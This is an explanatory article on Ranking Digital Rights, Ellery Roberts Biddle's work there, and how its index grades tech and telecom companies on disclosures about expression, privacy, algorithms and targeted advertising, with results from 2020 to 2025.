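# Ellery Roberts Biddle at Ranking Digital Rights and its corporate accountability index

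## Ranking Digital Rights and Biddle's work there

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research and advocacy organisation that grades large technology and telecommunications companies on how far they commit to respecting users' freedom of expression and privacy. Its researchers check each company's public policies, commitments and figures against a list of standards and publish the results as a ranking, the RDR Index, which first appeared in 2015 as the Corporate Accountability Index. Ellery Roberts Biddle, a journalist and digital rights advocate, co-wrote an RDR report on targeted advertising in March 2020, joined the staff that September as its first editorial director and later became its projects director.

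### Origins, funding and standards

Rebecca MacKinnon founded RDR in 2013 at New America, a Washington think tank. She had run CNN's bureaus in Beijing and Tokyo, and in 2012 she published *Consent of the Networked*, a book about the power companies and governments hold over people who use digital networks. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which later took RDR in, calls the book the project's "source code". MacKinnon and her colleagues spent two years on research and consultation before they released the first index, which covered 16 companies, in November 2015. The 2020 edition covered 26, according to the list of reports in Ranking Digital Rights' *Publications*.

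On 1 January 2024, RDR moved from New America to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, according to the Alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America*. Since April 2026 it has been independent, with the non-profit Superbloom Design taking legal and financial responsibility for it as its fiscal sponsor. Jan Rydzak, now RDR's executive director, and three colleagues explained the move in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*. They wrote that funding cuts and laws against NGOs had crippled many groups in the field since early 2025, and that the survivors felt pressure to accept corporate money. They also planned to look beyond the companies already in the index, at surveillance, streaming, gaming and financial technology firms and at the makers of generative AI.

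RDR's funding had been uncertain before. In *Ranking Digital Rights and new TED talk*, a post on her blog Consent of the Networked, MacKinnon mentioned a shaky start to 2016, before RDR found support for a second index. In its *Acknowledgments* for the 2022 Big Tech Scorecard, the edition of the index for digital platforms, RDR listed funders including the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Democracy Fund and the human rights bureau of the US State Department. It also stated that it takes no corporate funding. The State Department's support is awkward because RDR grades companies partly on how they handle government demands for user data and the removal of content. In 2026, after becoming independent, RDR announced a major award from a data breach lawsuit.

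RDR grades companies against international human rights standards. Compliance with local law would be a poor common measure, because a global platform works under many legal systems, and some of them require it to censor or spy on its users. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, sets out the two rights in question, privacy in Article 12 and freedom of opinion and expression in Article 19. The Declaration is addressed mainly to states, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover companies. They give companies their own responsibility to respect rights wherever they operate, to carry out human rights due diligence (a process for finding and reducing the harm their business may do) and to offer a remedy when they cause harm. In a 2016 submission to the UN, MacKinnon named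 the Guiding Principles among the foundations of RDR's method. No court enforces the Principles against companies, but a public ranking puts some pressure on them. MacKinnon, Maréchal and Priya Kumar argued the same year that companies otherwise have too little incentive from markets or regulators to protect all their users.

### The March 2020 report

Biddle began writing in 2010 for Global Voices, a citizen media network that MacKinnon had co-founded, and worked on its staff from 2013 to 2019, the last four years as advocacy director, according to Global Voices' *Ellery Roberts Biddle*. She edited its Netizen Report, a weekly digest of digital rights news, and in 2017 led a multi-region study of Free Basics, a Facebook app that gives free access to a limited set of online services.

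Biddle wrote her first work for RDR, *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, with Nathalie Maréchal, then RDR's senior policy analyst, before joining the staff herself. RDR published it on 17 March 2020 as the first report in a two-part series. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Team*, Maréchal was the lead author of the series, and its thesis goes back to an op-ed she wrote in 2018. Craig Newmark Philanthropies funded the series. The intended readers were US policymakers in an election year, and the companies discussed were Facebook, Twitter and Google.

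Maréchal and Biddle start with two kinds of algorithmic system, content-shaping and content moderation. Content-shaping algorithms decide what each person sees. A platform records what its users do and what they say about themselves, infers other traits (sometimes wrongly), and uses all this to estimate which available posts each person is most likely to engage with. It then puts those posts at the top. Advertising works similarly. An advertiser picks an audience by age, place, declared interest or inferred trait, and the platform's software looks for the people in that audience who are most likely to respond. More engagement brings in more advertising revenue and more data, and the additional data makes later targeting more precise.

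Without amplification, a false message about how to vote reaches the followers of whoever posted it. If it provokes a strong reaction, the ranking system may show it to many more people. If somebody pays to promote it, they can show it repeatedly to a chosen group of voters, while people outside the group, who might have corrected it, never see it. The wording is the same in all three cases, and Maréchal and Biddle attribute most of the harm to the differences in how the message is distributed.

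Content moderation algorithms find posts that break a company's rules and either remove them or pass them to human reviewers. The authors doubt that these tools can do as much as politicians want. RDR wrote in its announcement of the report, *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models* (2020), that the software cannot grasp context or intent. It may fail to distinguish a post that uses a slur from one that quotes the slur to condemn it. A company ordered to delete more posts, and faster, will therefore delete a good deal of legitimate speech as well.

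This is the core of their case against the bills then before Congress. Many of these would have amended or revoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Maréchal and Biddle argue that making companies liable for users' posts would push them to remove too much and leave the ranking and targeting untouched, so the next false post would travel just as far. Ranking Digital Rights summarised the alternative on the series page as regulating "reach rather than speech". The sequel, *Getting to the Source of Infodemics*, by Maréchal, MacKinnon and Dheere, uses a comparison from the oil industry to argue that nobody can clean up pollution downstream while ignoring the process upstream that produces it.

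Maréchal and Biddle drew on five years of research for RDR's index and on a pilot study, published at about the same time, in which RDR tested draft indicators (the standards on which it grades a company) for targeted advertising and algorithmic systems. This research supports the claim that the public knows very little about how platforms rank posts and choose audiences. It cannot show that ranking is the main reason falsehoods spread, because a disclosure grade measures what a company has published, not how its software affects public debate. For the causal claim, Maréchal and Biddle turn to cases, including Russian interference, radicalisation and the targeting of political ads. There is some tension between RDR's assertion in its announcement that companies could "significantly reduce" disinformation and hateful content by changing these systems and its concession there that only the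 platforms have the insight to know which changes to make.

That concession explains why nearly all the demands are for information. The authors want companies to set clear rules for content, explain how their content-shaping and moderation systems work, give users more control over what the platform promotes or targets to them, offer a right of appeal, and publish regular transparency reports with enforcement figures. They want Congress to require disclosure if companies will not disclose voluntarily. They postpone the question of whether to regulate the algorithms themselves until regulators and the public know more.

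Maréchal and colleagues wrote the second report, published on 27 May 2020, without Biddle. It goes much further than the first, calling for a federal privacy law that would bar companies from using third-party data to target individuals, a public database of all online ads, mandatory human rights due diligence, and an end to the dual-class shares that let a chief executive outvote other shareholders indefinitely.

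### Replies and objections

Facebook and Google answered the March report through the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organisation that invites companies to respond to criticism of their human rights record. Twitter did not respond, as the Centre's *Tech companies' surveillance-based business models raise human rights concerns & threaten democracy* (2020) notes.

Facebook (2020) pointed to its new human rights director, its independent Oversight Board and its removal of thousands of ad-targeting categories that might relate to protected characteristics. It also mentioned its 2018 decision to prioritise "authentic engagement" in the News Feed. That is an odd defence, because it confirms that Facebook can change what spreads by adjusting its ranking, as Maréchal and Biddle had said. Google (2020) sent links to its AI principles, its advertising policies and a page on how users can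 turn off personalised ads, which met part of the demand for user control. Neither company addressed the argument about the business model itself.

Writers on free speech raised harder objections five years later, in papers about regulating algorithms in general. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) presents algorithmic curation as editorial discretion, which the First Amendment protects. If that is right, regulating reach cannot be separated from regulating speech. An editor who chooses the front page exercises the same freedom as one who chooses what to print at all, so a law about what a platform may promote would be a law about speech. The paper adds that without algorithms, platforms could not manage the volume of material that users post.

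Maréchal and Biddle have a partial reply, since they asked for disclosure first and did not propose to abolish ranking. A requirement to publish rules and enforcement figures interferes with editorial choice much less than a requirement to rank posts in a certain way. But it still compels publication, and newspaper editors would resent an order to explain how they pick headlines. The modest proposals in the March report seem to withstand this objection better than the slogan does. The sequel's ban on certain kinds of targeting is more vulnerable to it, although its authors could defend the ban as a rule about the use of personal data.

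It is also uncertain whether Maréchal and Biddle are right that the business model is the root cause. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, questions common assumptions about what algorithms do to society and concludes that most of the mandates under consideration would probably do more harm than good. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more agnostic in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023. He attributes effects such as "rabbit holes" to the interaction between people and algorithms, and judges that researchers are not close to fully explaining the feedback loops, partly because their methods are immature and they lack access to the platforms. His view weakens Maréchal and Biddle's claim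 about the business model but strengthens their case for making companies open up, since nobody can settle the matter without access.

### Editorial director and projects director

Biddle joined RDR's staff in September 2020 as its first editorial director. Jessica Dheere succeeded MacKinnon as director the same month, a change New America (2020) announced on 2 September. RDR had until then centred its public work on the annual ranking, and now wanted to publish articles, graphics and social media posts all year round. Ranking Digital Rights' *Welcome Ellery and Aliya* describes Biddle's task as working with the research, technology and policy teams on new media products that would connect RDR's data with the policies behind them and the practical consequences for users. Aliya Bhatia joined as communications officer at the same time, to get this material to the people RDR hoped to influence.

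Much of the surviving work under Biddle's name from this period is the RADAR, RDR's newsletter. Her Ranking Digital Rights author page, *Ellery Roberts Biddle*, has four editions from October 2020 to March 2021. They are written as "we", for the organisation, so she may not have written every line despite the byline.

The newsletter's 9 October 2020 edition, "We've got our eyes on Apple", opens with the approaching US election and the disputes over disinformation and targeted political ads, the subject of the March report. It then turns to Apple, which seldom featured in those disputes. On 10 February 2021 the newsletter announced that the 2020 index would appear on the 24th, and promoted its findings on which company had come top, which had "tanked", and how Amazon and Alibaba had fared in their first year. A special edition, "When a crisis unfolds, how should companies respond?", followed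 on 3 March, a week after the launch. It begins by describing how RDR's staff followed fast-moving events in February while finishing the index.

As the timing of that last edition shows, the newsletter could connect RDR's scores to events while they were still in the news. RDR grades companies on, among other things, whether they explain how they handle government demands to restrict content or hand over user data. That explanation matters more in a crisis, when it may be all users have to work out what a company will do with their posts and data.

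Biddle later became projects director, though no source gives the date. RDR's staff page says she led its projects and policy teams "in building compelling narratives" about how companies' policies affect human rights, which seems similar to her editorial job but with more people to manage. The page is undated, but it refers to 2020 in the past tense and lists MacKinnon only as founder, which suggests it was written in 2021 or later. Biddle was still writing for RDR on 25 May 2021, when she said goodbye to MacKinnon, an old colleague from Global Voices, in *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon* (Biddle, 2021).

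Neither job description includes designing indicators or scoring companies. The staff page credits Maréchal with leading the expansion of the method to targeted advertising and algorithmic systems, and lists Veszna Wessenauer, the programme manager, as mainly responsible for planning and managing the index's research and production.

The date of Biddle's departure is equally uncertain. New America's *Ellery Roberts Biddle* refers to her time as projects director in the past tense but gives no years. The best evidence is the 2022 Big Tech Scorecard. Its acknowledgments list a team of twelve, from director to research analyst, that does not include Biddle. She appears instead under "Special Thanks", as one of eight people RDR thanks "for their contributions to this edition", without saying what each contributed. Three of the other seven, Bhatia, Amy Brouillette and Lisa Gutermuth, had appeared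 with her on the earlier staff page and are also missing from the team list. Most likely all four had left by the time RDR drew it up.

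## The 2020 index: how companies were graded and what it found

RDR published the 2020 index, its fifth, on 24 February 2021, about five months after Biddle became editorial director. It graded 26 companies, of which 14 are digital platforms, including Google, Facebook, Apple, Kakao in South Korea and Mail.Ru in Russia, and 12 are telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Vodafone and MTN. Amazon and Alibaba appeared for the first time. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology*, researchers considered only policies in force between 9 February 2019 and 15 September 2020, and measured them against 58 indicators. The indicators, released in June 2020, include 11 on governance, 24 on freedom of expression and information, and 23 on privacy (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020).

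Biddle's signed contribution to the index is an essay, "Moving fast and breaking us all", which she wrote with research analyst Jie Zhang. RDR published it with the results as one of three companion pieces. In her introduction to the index, *The decision only we can make*, Dheere describes the essay's subject as algorithms that make life-altering decisions about people and that even their makers cannot adequately explain. Biddle joined the staff after RDR finished the indicators, and the acknowledgements credit seven of her colleagues, including Zhang, with the research and consultation for the indicators.

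### From public documents to a score

RDR grades a telecommunications company on the policies of the parent and of its operating company in its home market. For the Spanish company Telefónica, this covered the prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and broadband services it sells in Spain as Movistar. RDR grades a platform company on up to five services. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Companies* lists Facebook's four as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. RDR's outside researchers, 32 people in 17 countries, read the policies in the language of the relevant market.

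According to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*, one researcher then checks whether the answers from the 2019 index still hold and answers any new questions. Another checks that work, and RDR's staff settle any disagreements between the two. The company then sees its preliminary results and can send written comments or further documents. Staff consider what it sends, compare answers across all the companies so that equal disclosures get equal credit, and assign the final scores.

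RDR often held calls with companies to discuss the preliminary results, but it changed a grade only if the company identified a public document that supported the change. Anything else a company said could inform the written commentary but earned no points. Because of this rule, outsiders can check a grade by reading the same documents.

RDR also makes no allowance for national law. Spanish law obliges Telefónica to require government identification from prepaid mobile customers, but RDR grades the company as if it had chosen to. Where a law stops a company from publishing exact figures on government demands, the company still loses the points, and RDR encourages it to lobby for a better law. This keeps one standard for every country, but it means that scores partly reflect where a company has its headquarters. The effect is probably largest in China. MacKinnon wrote in another of the companion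 essays, which Dheere quotes, that the legal and political system there "severely handicapped" how far Chinese companies could improve.

The arithmetic starts with the elements, the specific questions that make up an indicator. Researchers choose one of five answers to each:

- "Yes" (full disclosure) earns 100 points.
- "Partial" earns 50, for a disclosure that covers some of what the element requires.
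- "No" earns 0. The company has published something on the subject, but it does not give users what the element requires.
- "No disclosure found" also earns 0. The researchers found nothing relevant on the company's website.
- "Not applicable" drops the element from the calculation, so that it counts neither for nor against the company.

One of the new indicators, F3(c), covers a company's rules for targeting advertisements. The table lists its five elements, shortened from Ranking Digital Rights' *F3(c). Advertising targeting rules and enforcement*. The company and its answers are invented. It runs a social network and a video service, and the video service does not use algorithms to generate audience categories.

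| Does the company clearly disclose... | Social network | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. whether it lets third parties target users with ads | Yes: 100 | Yes: 100 |
| 2. which kinds of targeting it forbids | Partial: 50 | Yes: 100 |
| 3. that advertisers may not target specific individuals | No disclosure found: 0 | No: 0 |
| 4. that people review audience categories generated by algorithms before use | No disclosure found: 0 | Not applicable |
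| 5. how it finds ads or accounts that break its rules | Partial: 50 | No disclosure found: 0 |
| **Average** | **200 ÷ 5 = 40** | **200 ÷ 4 = 50** |

The company's score on F3(c) is 45, the average of its two services' scores. Each service has equal weight, even if the social network has ten times as many users. If the researchers had answered "no" to the fourth question for the video service, its average would have dropped from 50 to 40 and the company's score from 45 to 40. Deciding what applies to a service can therefore affect the score as much as interpreting a policy.

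RDR then averages a company's results across all the indicators that apply to it. Up to 58 can apply, so no single indicator changes the total much. The invented company could rewrite its targeting rules to earn full marks on F3(c) and still gain less than one point overall.

Governance carries less weight than the other two categories because each indicator counts once and governance has fewer of them. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* gives Telefónica 82% on governance, 35% on freedom of expression and 47% on privacy. The simple average of those figures is almost 55%, but the company's published total is 49%, which matches an average weighted by the number of indicators in each category. Governance makes up less than a fifth of the total, so a company with good committees and commitments can still get a middling score if it tells users little about specific practices.

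### The indicators on advertising and algorithms

In the 2019 index, RDR revised two governance indicators to cover the human rights risks of algorithms and targeted advertising. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR Index Methodology Development (2019-2020)* describes the larger expansion, which began early that year. In February 2019 RDR published papers on targeted advertising, with scenarios of how it could harm people's rights and examples of good practice by companies, and in July it did the same for algorithmic systems. It consulted more than 90 experts from civil society, universities, companies and government, and published draft indicators in October.

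In its drafts, *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2019), Ranking Digital Rights based its rationale on the same argument about advertising revenue that Maréchal and Biddle made in a report published five months later. It pointed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which data collected for advertising was used for political manipulation, and to the spread of hateful content before the violence in Myanmar in 2017. It focused on four risks: algorithms that rank and recommend content, automated content moderation, the use of personal data for purposes other than the original one, and automated systems' tendency to be biased or open to manipulation. For lack of resources, it left out companies' use of algorithms beyond their consumer products and the use of customers' data to develop algorithmic systems.

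These risks led RDR to add freedom from discrimination and the right to receive information to the rights it considers. The drafters' argument for the first was rather too broad. They took a dictionary definition of discrimination as treating people differently, "especially in an unfair way", and concluded that "personalization is discrimination". By that standard, a music service discriminates against people who like jazz by recommending jazz to them. The indicators do not depend on this claim, since they only require companies to assess whether their advertising and algorithms carry a risk of discrimination. That is reasonable for a system that could, for example, show job advertisements to men and not to women.

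RDR's research team began testing the drafts on companies in late October 2019. Its report on the pilot, published in March 2020, lists the most challenging subjects as policies on algorithmic systems, policies on bots, and users' access to data about how advertisers target them (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020). RDR kept indicators for the first two and dropped the separate indicator for the third. It published a complete draft for another round of comments in April and announced the final version, published on 8 June, in *Tackling targeted ads and algorithms*.

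Four elements from the final text give an idea of how demanding the new standards are:

- **Risk assessment (G4c).** Does the company assess the discrimination risks of its targeted advertising? It can earn full credit without publishing its findings, which may be sensitive. It has to disclose that it makes such assessments and what the process covers.
- **Ranking (F12).** Does the company explain how its algorithms select, recommend or rank content, "including the variables that influence these systems"? A remark that the feed is personalised would not be enough. Users have to be able to find out what the personalisation depends on.
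- **Enforcement (F4c).** Does the company publish the number of advertisements it restricted under each of its targeting rules? Full credit requires figures broken down by rule, and a single total does not meet the requirement.
- **Default settings (P7).** Does the company disclose that targeted advertising is off by default? It gets full credit only if its public policies say so clearly.

The last of these elements works differently from the one on ranking. A company can satisfy the ranking element by accurately describing almost any system, including one that promotes whatever makes people angry. But a company that tells its users that targeted advertising is on by default gets no credit for that under P7. The same applies to the element in F3(c) on targeting specific individuals. The difference is in the wording, because RDR asks whether a company discloses "whether" it does something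 in some elements, and "that" it does or does not do it in others. A low score can therefore mean either that a company has been secretive or that it has been clear about a policy RDR disapproves of.

### What the index found

Twitter came first among the platforms with 53%, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Will we govern tech?*. Microsoft and Verizon Media, then the parent of Yahoo, took the next two places, followed by Google (48%), Facebook, Apple (43%) and Kakao (42%). The Russian companies Yandex and Mail.Ru were 15 points behind Kakao, both with 27%. Alibaba and Baidu each had 25%, Samsung 23% and Tencent 22%. Amazon came last with 20%.

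Telefónica scored highest among the telecommunications companies, with 49%. AT&T was third with 37%, and Ooredoo of Qatar had the lowest score in the whole index, 6%. Ranking Digital Rights told subscribers on launch day that only two of the 26 companies had scored above 50% (*Explore the 2020 RDR Index*, 2021). Dheere did not think even the leaders had earned a passing grade.

No company did well in every category. Twitter owed its position to freedom of expression, where it had the highest score of any company. It was comparatively open about how it enforced its content rules and about government demands for censorship. Its governance was weak, and Ranking Digital Rights also criticised it for disclosing too little about security in a year when hackers had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Telefónica had almost the opposite profile, with a governance score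 nearly 20 points above that of any other company.

RDR gave Amazon's result the most attention. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* reports that the company disclosed very little about how it handles and secures users' data and nothing about how long it keeps the data. Alibaba scored five points higher, probably because China had tightened its rules on personal data. But Amazon disclosed more about how it responds to government demands for data, and RDR judged that Amazon appeared to do more than Alibaba to protect people from their own government, at least in its home market. The total score does not show this difference, which would matter more to a dissident than a clear policy on data retention. Alibaba's higher score therefore does not mean that its users were safer.

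Companies did worst on the new indicators. Only Telefónica and Vodafone published a commitment to respect human rights when developing and using algorithms. No social media service adequately explained how it recommends and amplifies posts or advertisements. All 12 telecommunications companies had moved into mobile advertising, but none published figures on how it enforced its targeting rules. None of the 26 companies disclosed assessing the risks that targeted advertising poses to freedom of expression or privacy.

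That last finding is striking because most of the companies already did some kind of human rights due diligence. Dheere counts 19 in 2020, up from eight in 2015. The index had also grown from 16 companies to 26, so the share rose less steeply, from half to nearly three quarters. The number of companies that committed to protecting freedom of expression, privacy or both rose from nine to 19. Seven companies published at least some data on the content they removed or the accounts they suspended for breaking their rules, up from none in 2015. Companies had evidently become used to examining what governments might demand of them, but they were much less forthcoming about how they made their money.

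### Why most scores fell

Ranking Digital Rights (2019) ranked Microsoft first, with Google and Verizon Media tied for second. In the 2020 index, Google lost more than 13 points and fell to fourth, and Facebook lost more than 11 and fell to fifth. In its newsletter *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021), RDR gave Google the "dubious distinction" of the largest decline.

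Most of this decline came from a harder test. RDR separately scored each company on the indicators comparable with those of 2019, and on these every company from the earlier index improved except Google and AT&T. Telefónica, for instance, gained 4.3 points. Facebook and Microsoft improved slightly, so the changes in method account for their entire decline. Google also did worse on questions that had stayed the same, so the changes explain only part of its decline. The "dubious distinction" therefore seems fair to Google, but the totals don't show that Facebook or Microsoft had become more secretive.

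RDR estimates that the new indicators on algorithms and advertising lowered many companies' scores by five points. Fifteen of the 58 indicators deal only with advertising, algorithms or the traits that companies infer about their users. A company that averaged 55 on the other 43 indicators and 35 on these 15 would score just under 50 in total, about five points lower than before, even if it had not withdrawn any policies.

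The same calculation explains why the biggest declines were among companies that had previously scored well. A company that averages 60 on the other indicators can lose more than 15 points if it scores zero on the 15 indicators, while one that averages 15 can lose at most four. Etisalat, Axiata and Baidu raised their totals but still disclosed much less than the companies whose scores fell.

RDR also split some of the old indicators, according to its *Summary of revisions to the final 2020 Corporate Accountability Index methodology* (2020). One indicator had covered both government and private requests to remove content. RDR divided it in two to show that companies tend to be less open about private requests. RDR describes such changes as structural and maintains that they leave its standards unchanged. But when every indicator counts equally, splitting one in two doubles the weight of its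 subject, which can change a company's total score. This may partly explain why some of the largest platforms fell by much more than five points.

Twitter's and Apple's scores fell less than those of the other US platforms because both companies did better on the new indicators. Twitter did relatively well on the new freedom of expression indicators, and Apple on those covering the transparency of its ad targeting policies and users' control over how it uses their information. Apple was also the second most improved platform on the comparable indicators, mainly because of a new human rights policy and better information about the apps it removes from its store. Every US company's total score still fell, including that of Twitter, which ranked first for the first time with a lower score than the year before.

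## The 2022 Big Tech Scorecard and how scores have moved since

RDR published its next ranking in April 2022 under a new name, the Big Tech Scorecard. It covered 14 digital platform companies and 43 of their services, and left telecommunications companies for a separate edition later that year. It was the first chance to see whether companies had responded to the 2020 standards on algorithms and advertising.

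### The April 2022 ranking

In Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022), Twitter came first again, with 56%, and Amazon and Tencent tied for last with 25%. The table compares the 2022 scores with those from the next platform edition, in April 2025, as listed in *Ranking digital rights*, a summary by Altiorem, an online library on sustainable finance.

| Company | 2022 (%) | 2025 (%) |
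|---|---|---|
| Twitter (later X) | 56 | 40 |
| Yahoo (formerly Verizon Media) | 54 | not ranked |
| Microsoft | 50 | 50 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 47 | 49 |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | 46 | 47 |
| Apple | 44 | 44 |
| Kakao | 44 | 44 |
| Yandex | 35 | 37 |
| Baidu | 28 | 33 |
| VK (formerly Mail.Ru) | 28 | 27 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 33 |
| Samsung | 26 | 28 |
| Amazon | 25 | 27 |
| Tencent | 25 | 30 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | not ranked | 43 |

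Yandex gained the most in 2022, 7.6 points. It had begun publishing transparency reports with some information on how it handles government demands for user data, and it disclosed a policy on data breaches for the first time. Ranking Digital Rights' *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?* adds that Yandex published the number of advertisements it had restricted for breaking its rules. RDR considered only policies in force on 1 November 2021, almost four months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The gain fairly reflects what Yandex had published by then, but it is a poor guide to what users could expect when the Scorecard came out in April 2022. By that time, Lev Gershenzon, a former Yandex manager, had accused the company in an open letter of hiding information about the invasion, as RDR noted on Yandex's scorecard.

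Google was the only company whose score fell, by about a point. In *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard*, Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues (2022) attribute the drop to outdated policies on encryption in Gmail and Google Drive and on telling people when a search leads to restricted content. (Biddle is not among the seven authors.) They also write that Google had removed the commitment on search, which would be more serious than letting it become outdated. Microsoft also lost points because of an old document. It had explained Outlook's use of unique encryption keys in a 2014 blog post but never in a formal policy, and RDR decided that the post was too old to count, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Microsoft Corp*. Excluding old documents is reasonable, since users can hardly rely on an old blog post, but it means a company can lose points without changing anything it does.

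Twitter ranked first, as it had in 2020, because of its openness about content moderation. As RDR prepared to release the results, Twitter accepted a $44 billion bid from Elon Musk, who wanted less content moderation. Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press remarked on the irony, and RDR reprinted the passage in its 28 April newsletter.

RDR's headline finding was that, for the sixth edition in a row, no platform had earned a "passing grade". RDR does not define a passing grade in the Scorecard, the key findings or the executive summary, which describes all 14 scores as failing. Microsoft scored 62% in 2017 and 2019, and Alphabet scored 65% in 2017. If these scores were also failures, the pass mark must be above 65%. RDR is entitled to set a high standard, but Twitter could not have worked out from these documents how far its 56% was from a pass, so the phrase seems to be more a judgment of the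 industry than a measurement.

### Algorithms and advertising

Abrougui and colleagues asked whether companies had made progress on the standards introduced in 2020, and answered "a resounding no". Yahoo had the best score for transparency about algorithms, 22.45%. No company earned more than half the available points on targeted advertising, which was also true in 2020. Apple came last in that area with 19.82%.

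One of the indicators on algorithms measures whether a company gives users access to its policies on how it builds and trains algorithmic systems, as distinct from how it uses them. Only Microsoft earned any credit for this, and only because RDR had added LinkedIn to the services it graded. LinkedIn vaguely explained how it uses people's data to develop machine learning models and how it deals with bias in large AI systems. But LinkedIn's weak disclosures on freedom of expression held down Microsoft's total score.

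Companies were somewhat more open about how they rank and recommend content, but most did not explain what control users have over it. No company committed to inferring only the information about users that it needs to provide its service. Companies usually had rules for ad content and targeting but published almost nothing about enforcing them. Microsoft published the most enforcement data, for its search engine Bing. None of the 14 companies had announced a full human rights assessment of its ad targeting. Meta's civil rights audit came closest, but it dealt mainly with discrimination in the United States.

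The most tangible change for users came from China's new Personal Information Protection Law. To comply with it, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent let people opt out of algorithmic recommendations on their major services. Being able to opt out is arguably worth more to users than a well-written explanation of a system they can't switch off.

Apple ranked last on advertising, with 19.82%, despite its reputation for protecting privacy. It had recently introduced App Tracking Transparency, which lets people refuse to be tracked by other companies' apps, and Meta expected the feature to cost it $10 billion a year in advertising revenue. Abrougui and colleagues found the score "hard to reconcile" with Apple's campaign against tracking. But the feature restricts what other companies may do on Apple's devices, while the score largely depends on how much Apple publishes of its own advertising rules, enforcement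 figures and risk assessments. The score is therefore not evidence that Apple tracks people more than Meta or Google does. It also doesn't show that Apple's advertising practices are sound, because outsiders can't check rules that Apple doesn't publish.

The same contrast appeared three years later, when Apple came last on targeted advertising with 20% and first on privacy with 55%. Ranking Digital Rights' *Apple, Inc* credits the privacy result mainly to Apple's commitment to encryption and the control it gives users over some kinds of data collection. But in January 2025 Apple paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had recorded private conversations and shared the data with third parties. Nobody could have discovered such a practice by grading Apple's privacy policy.

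### TikTok, Douyin and ByteDance

RDR did not rank TikTok in 2022, but it had studied the service in July 2021. Three of its researchers, Rogoff, Wessenauer and Zhang, compared TikTok's policies for US users with those of Douyin, its counterpart in China, and looked at their parent company, ByteDance. They used 39 of the 58 indicators, choosing those that covered the main risks to users, and compared the results with Instagram's from the 2020 index. They also drew on leaked documents and other people's technical research, which RDR does not use to score companies in the ranking.

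TikTok's policies on speech and privacy largely matched those of its American competitors Instagram and YouTube, and its explanation of how it recommends videos scored better than that of any service in the 2020 index. But according to the leaks, TikTok's staff could overrule the algorithm by assigning videos to different levels of amplification, which the public explanation did not mention.

Douyin was clearer than TikTok about what data it collects, infers and keeps. It also earned full marks for its policy on data breaches, while TikTok had published nothing about them. Rogoff and colleagues attribute both results to Chinese law, and add that the authorities had reprimanded Douyin for poor compliance with the rules on data collection. TikTok was more open about government demands. It published regular figures by country, although these included no requests for data from China. Douyin disclosed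 almost nothing, though a former ByteDance employee claimed that the company received up to 100 censorship demands a day.

American politicians mostly wanted to know whether the Chinese government could access TikTok users' data. Rogoff and colleagues answered, "It's hard to say." TikTok stated that it stored US data in the United States, with a backup in Singapore, and the Citizen Lab, a research group, had found technical precautions similar to those of US platforms. Nobody outside the company could verify the rest. That seems the right answer from a method based on public documents, though both sides of the argument about banning the app would have liked a firmer one.

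ByteDance entered the ranking in 2025, in sixth place with 43%. Ranking Digital Rights' *ByteDance Ltd* gives it 11% on governance (the second-lowest score of any company), 54% on freedom of expression (the highest) and 46% on privacy. By then TikTok had pledged to respect human rights, which it had not done in 2021, but ByteDance had made no such commitment for the whole group. TikTok was also the only platform to say clearly that advertisers may not target specific individuals, but it still had no published policy for data breaches.

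ByteDance's first place on freedom of expression should be read with care, because TikTok was its only service graded. YouTube scored higher than TikTok, but Alphabet's other services brought its average down. RDR left out Douyin, although it grades Alibaba and Tencent on their services in China. Douyin discloses almost nothing about government demands, so including it would probably have lowered ByteDance's score by a good many points. ByteDance's 54% is therefore comparable with Meta's result, but hardly with Tencent's.

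### The 2025 platform edition

RDR released the 2025 edition on 28 April. It used the same indicators as the 2022 Scorecard and again covered 14 companies and 43 services, assessing policies in force on 1 August 2024. Microsoft ranked first with 50%, the same score that put it third in 2022. It moved up because X's score had fallen and because RDR had dropped Yahoo, whose private-equity ownership did not fit the selection criteria of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which hosted RDR at the time.

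X fell from first place to seventh. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) puts the loss at 14.62 points, the largest in the history of the index. The table above shows a loss of 16 because RDR re-evaluated a few of the 2022 answers to make the two editions comparable. X lost points because it disclosed less, not because the questions got harder, as they did in 2020. It stopped disclosing who in the company oversees human rights and whether it consults outside groups. It published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and removed many older ones from its website. It released a new report in September 2024, a month too late to count, so X was somewhat more open by the time the index was published than its score implies.

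RDR connects the change to Musk's purchase, after which X became a private company and eliminated its human rights team. Private companies have fewer legal duties to publish information about how they govern themselves, and X and ByteDance had the two lowest governance scores. But private ownership does not fully explain the change, since Yahoo was already private when it came second in 2022. Despite its low governance score, X came first for transparency about data handling and second on targeted advertising.

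The Chinese companies improved most. Alibaba rose from 26% to 33%, Tencent from 25% to 30% and Baidu from 28% to 33%, mostly through gains in governance. Alibaba pledged to respect human rights, set up privacy oversight and a whistleblower programme, and became the first Chinese company to explain in detail how its main algorithms work. RDR attributes the improvement to the Chinese government's crackdown on the industry and to pressure from international investors. All three companies still said nothing about government demands for censorship and user data.

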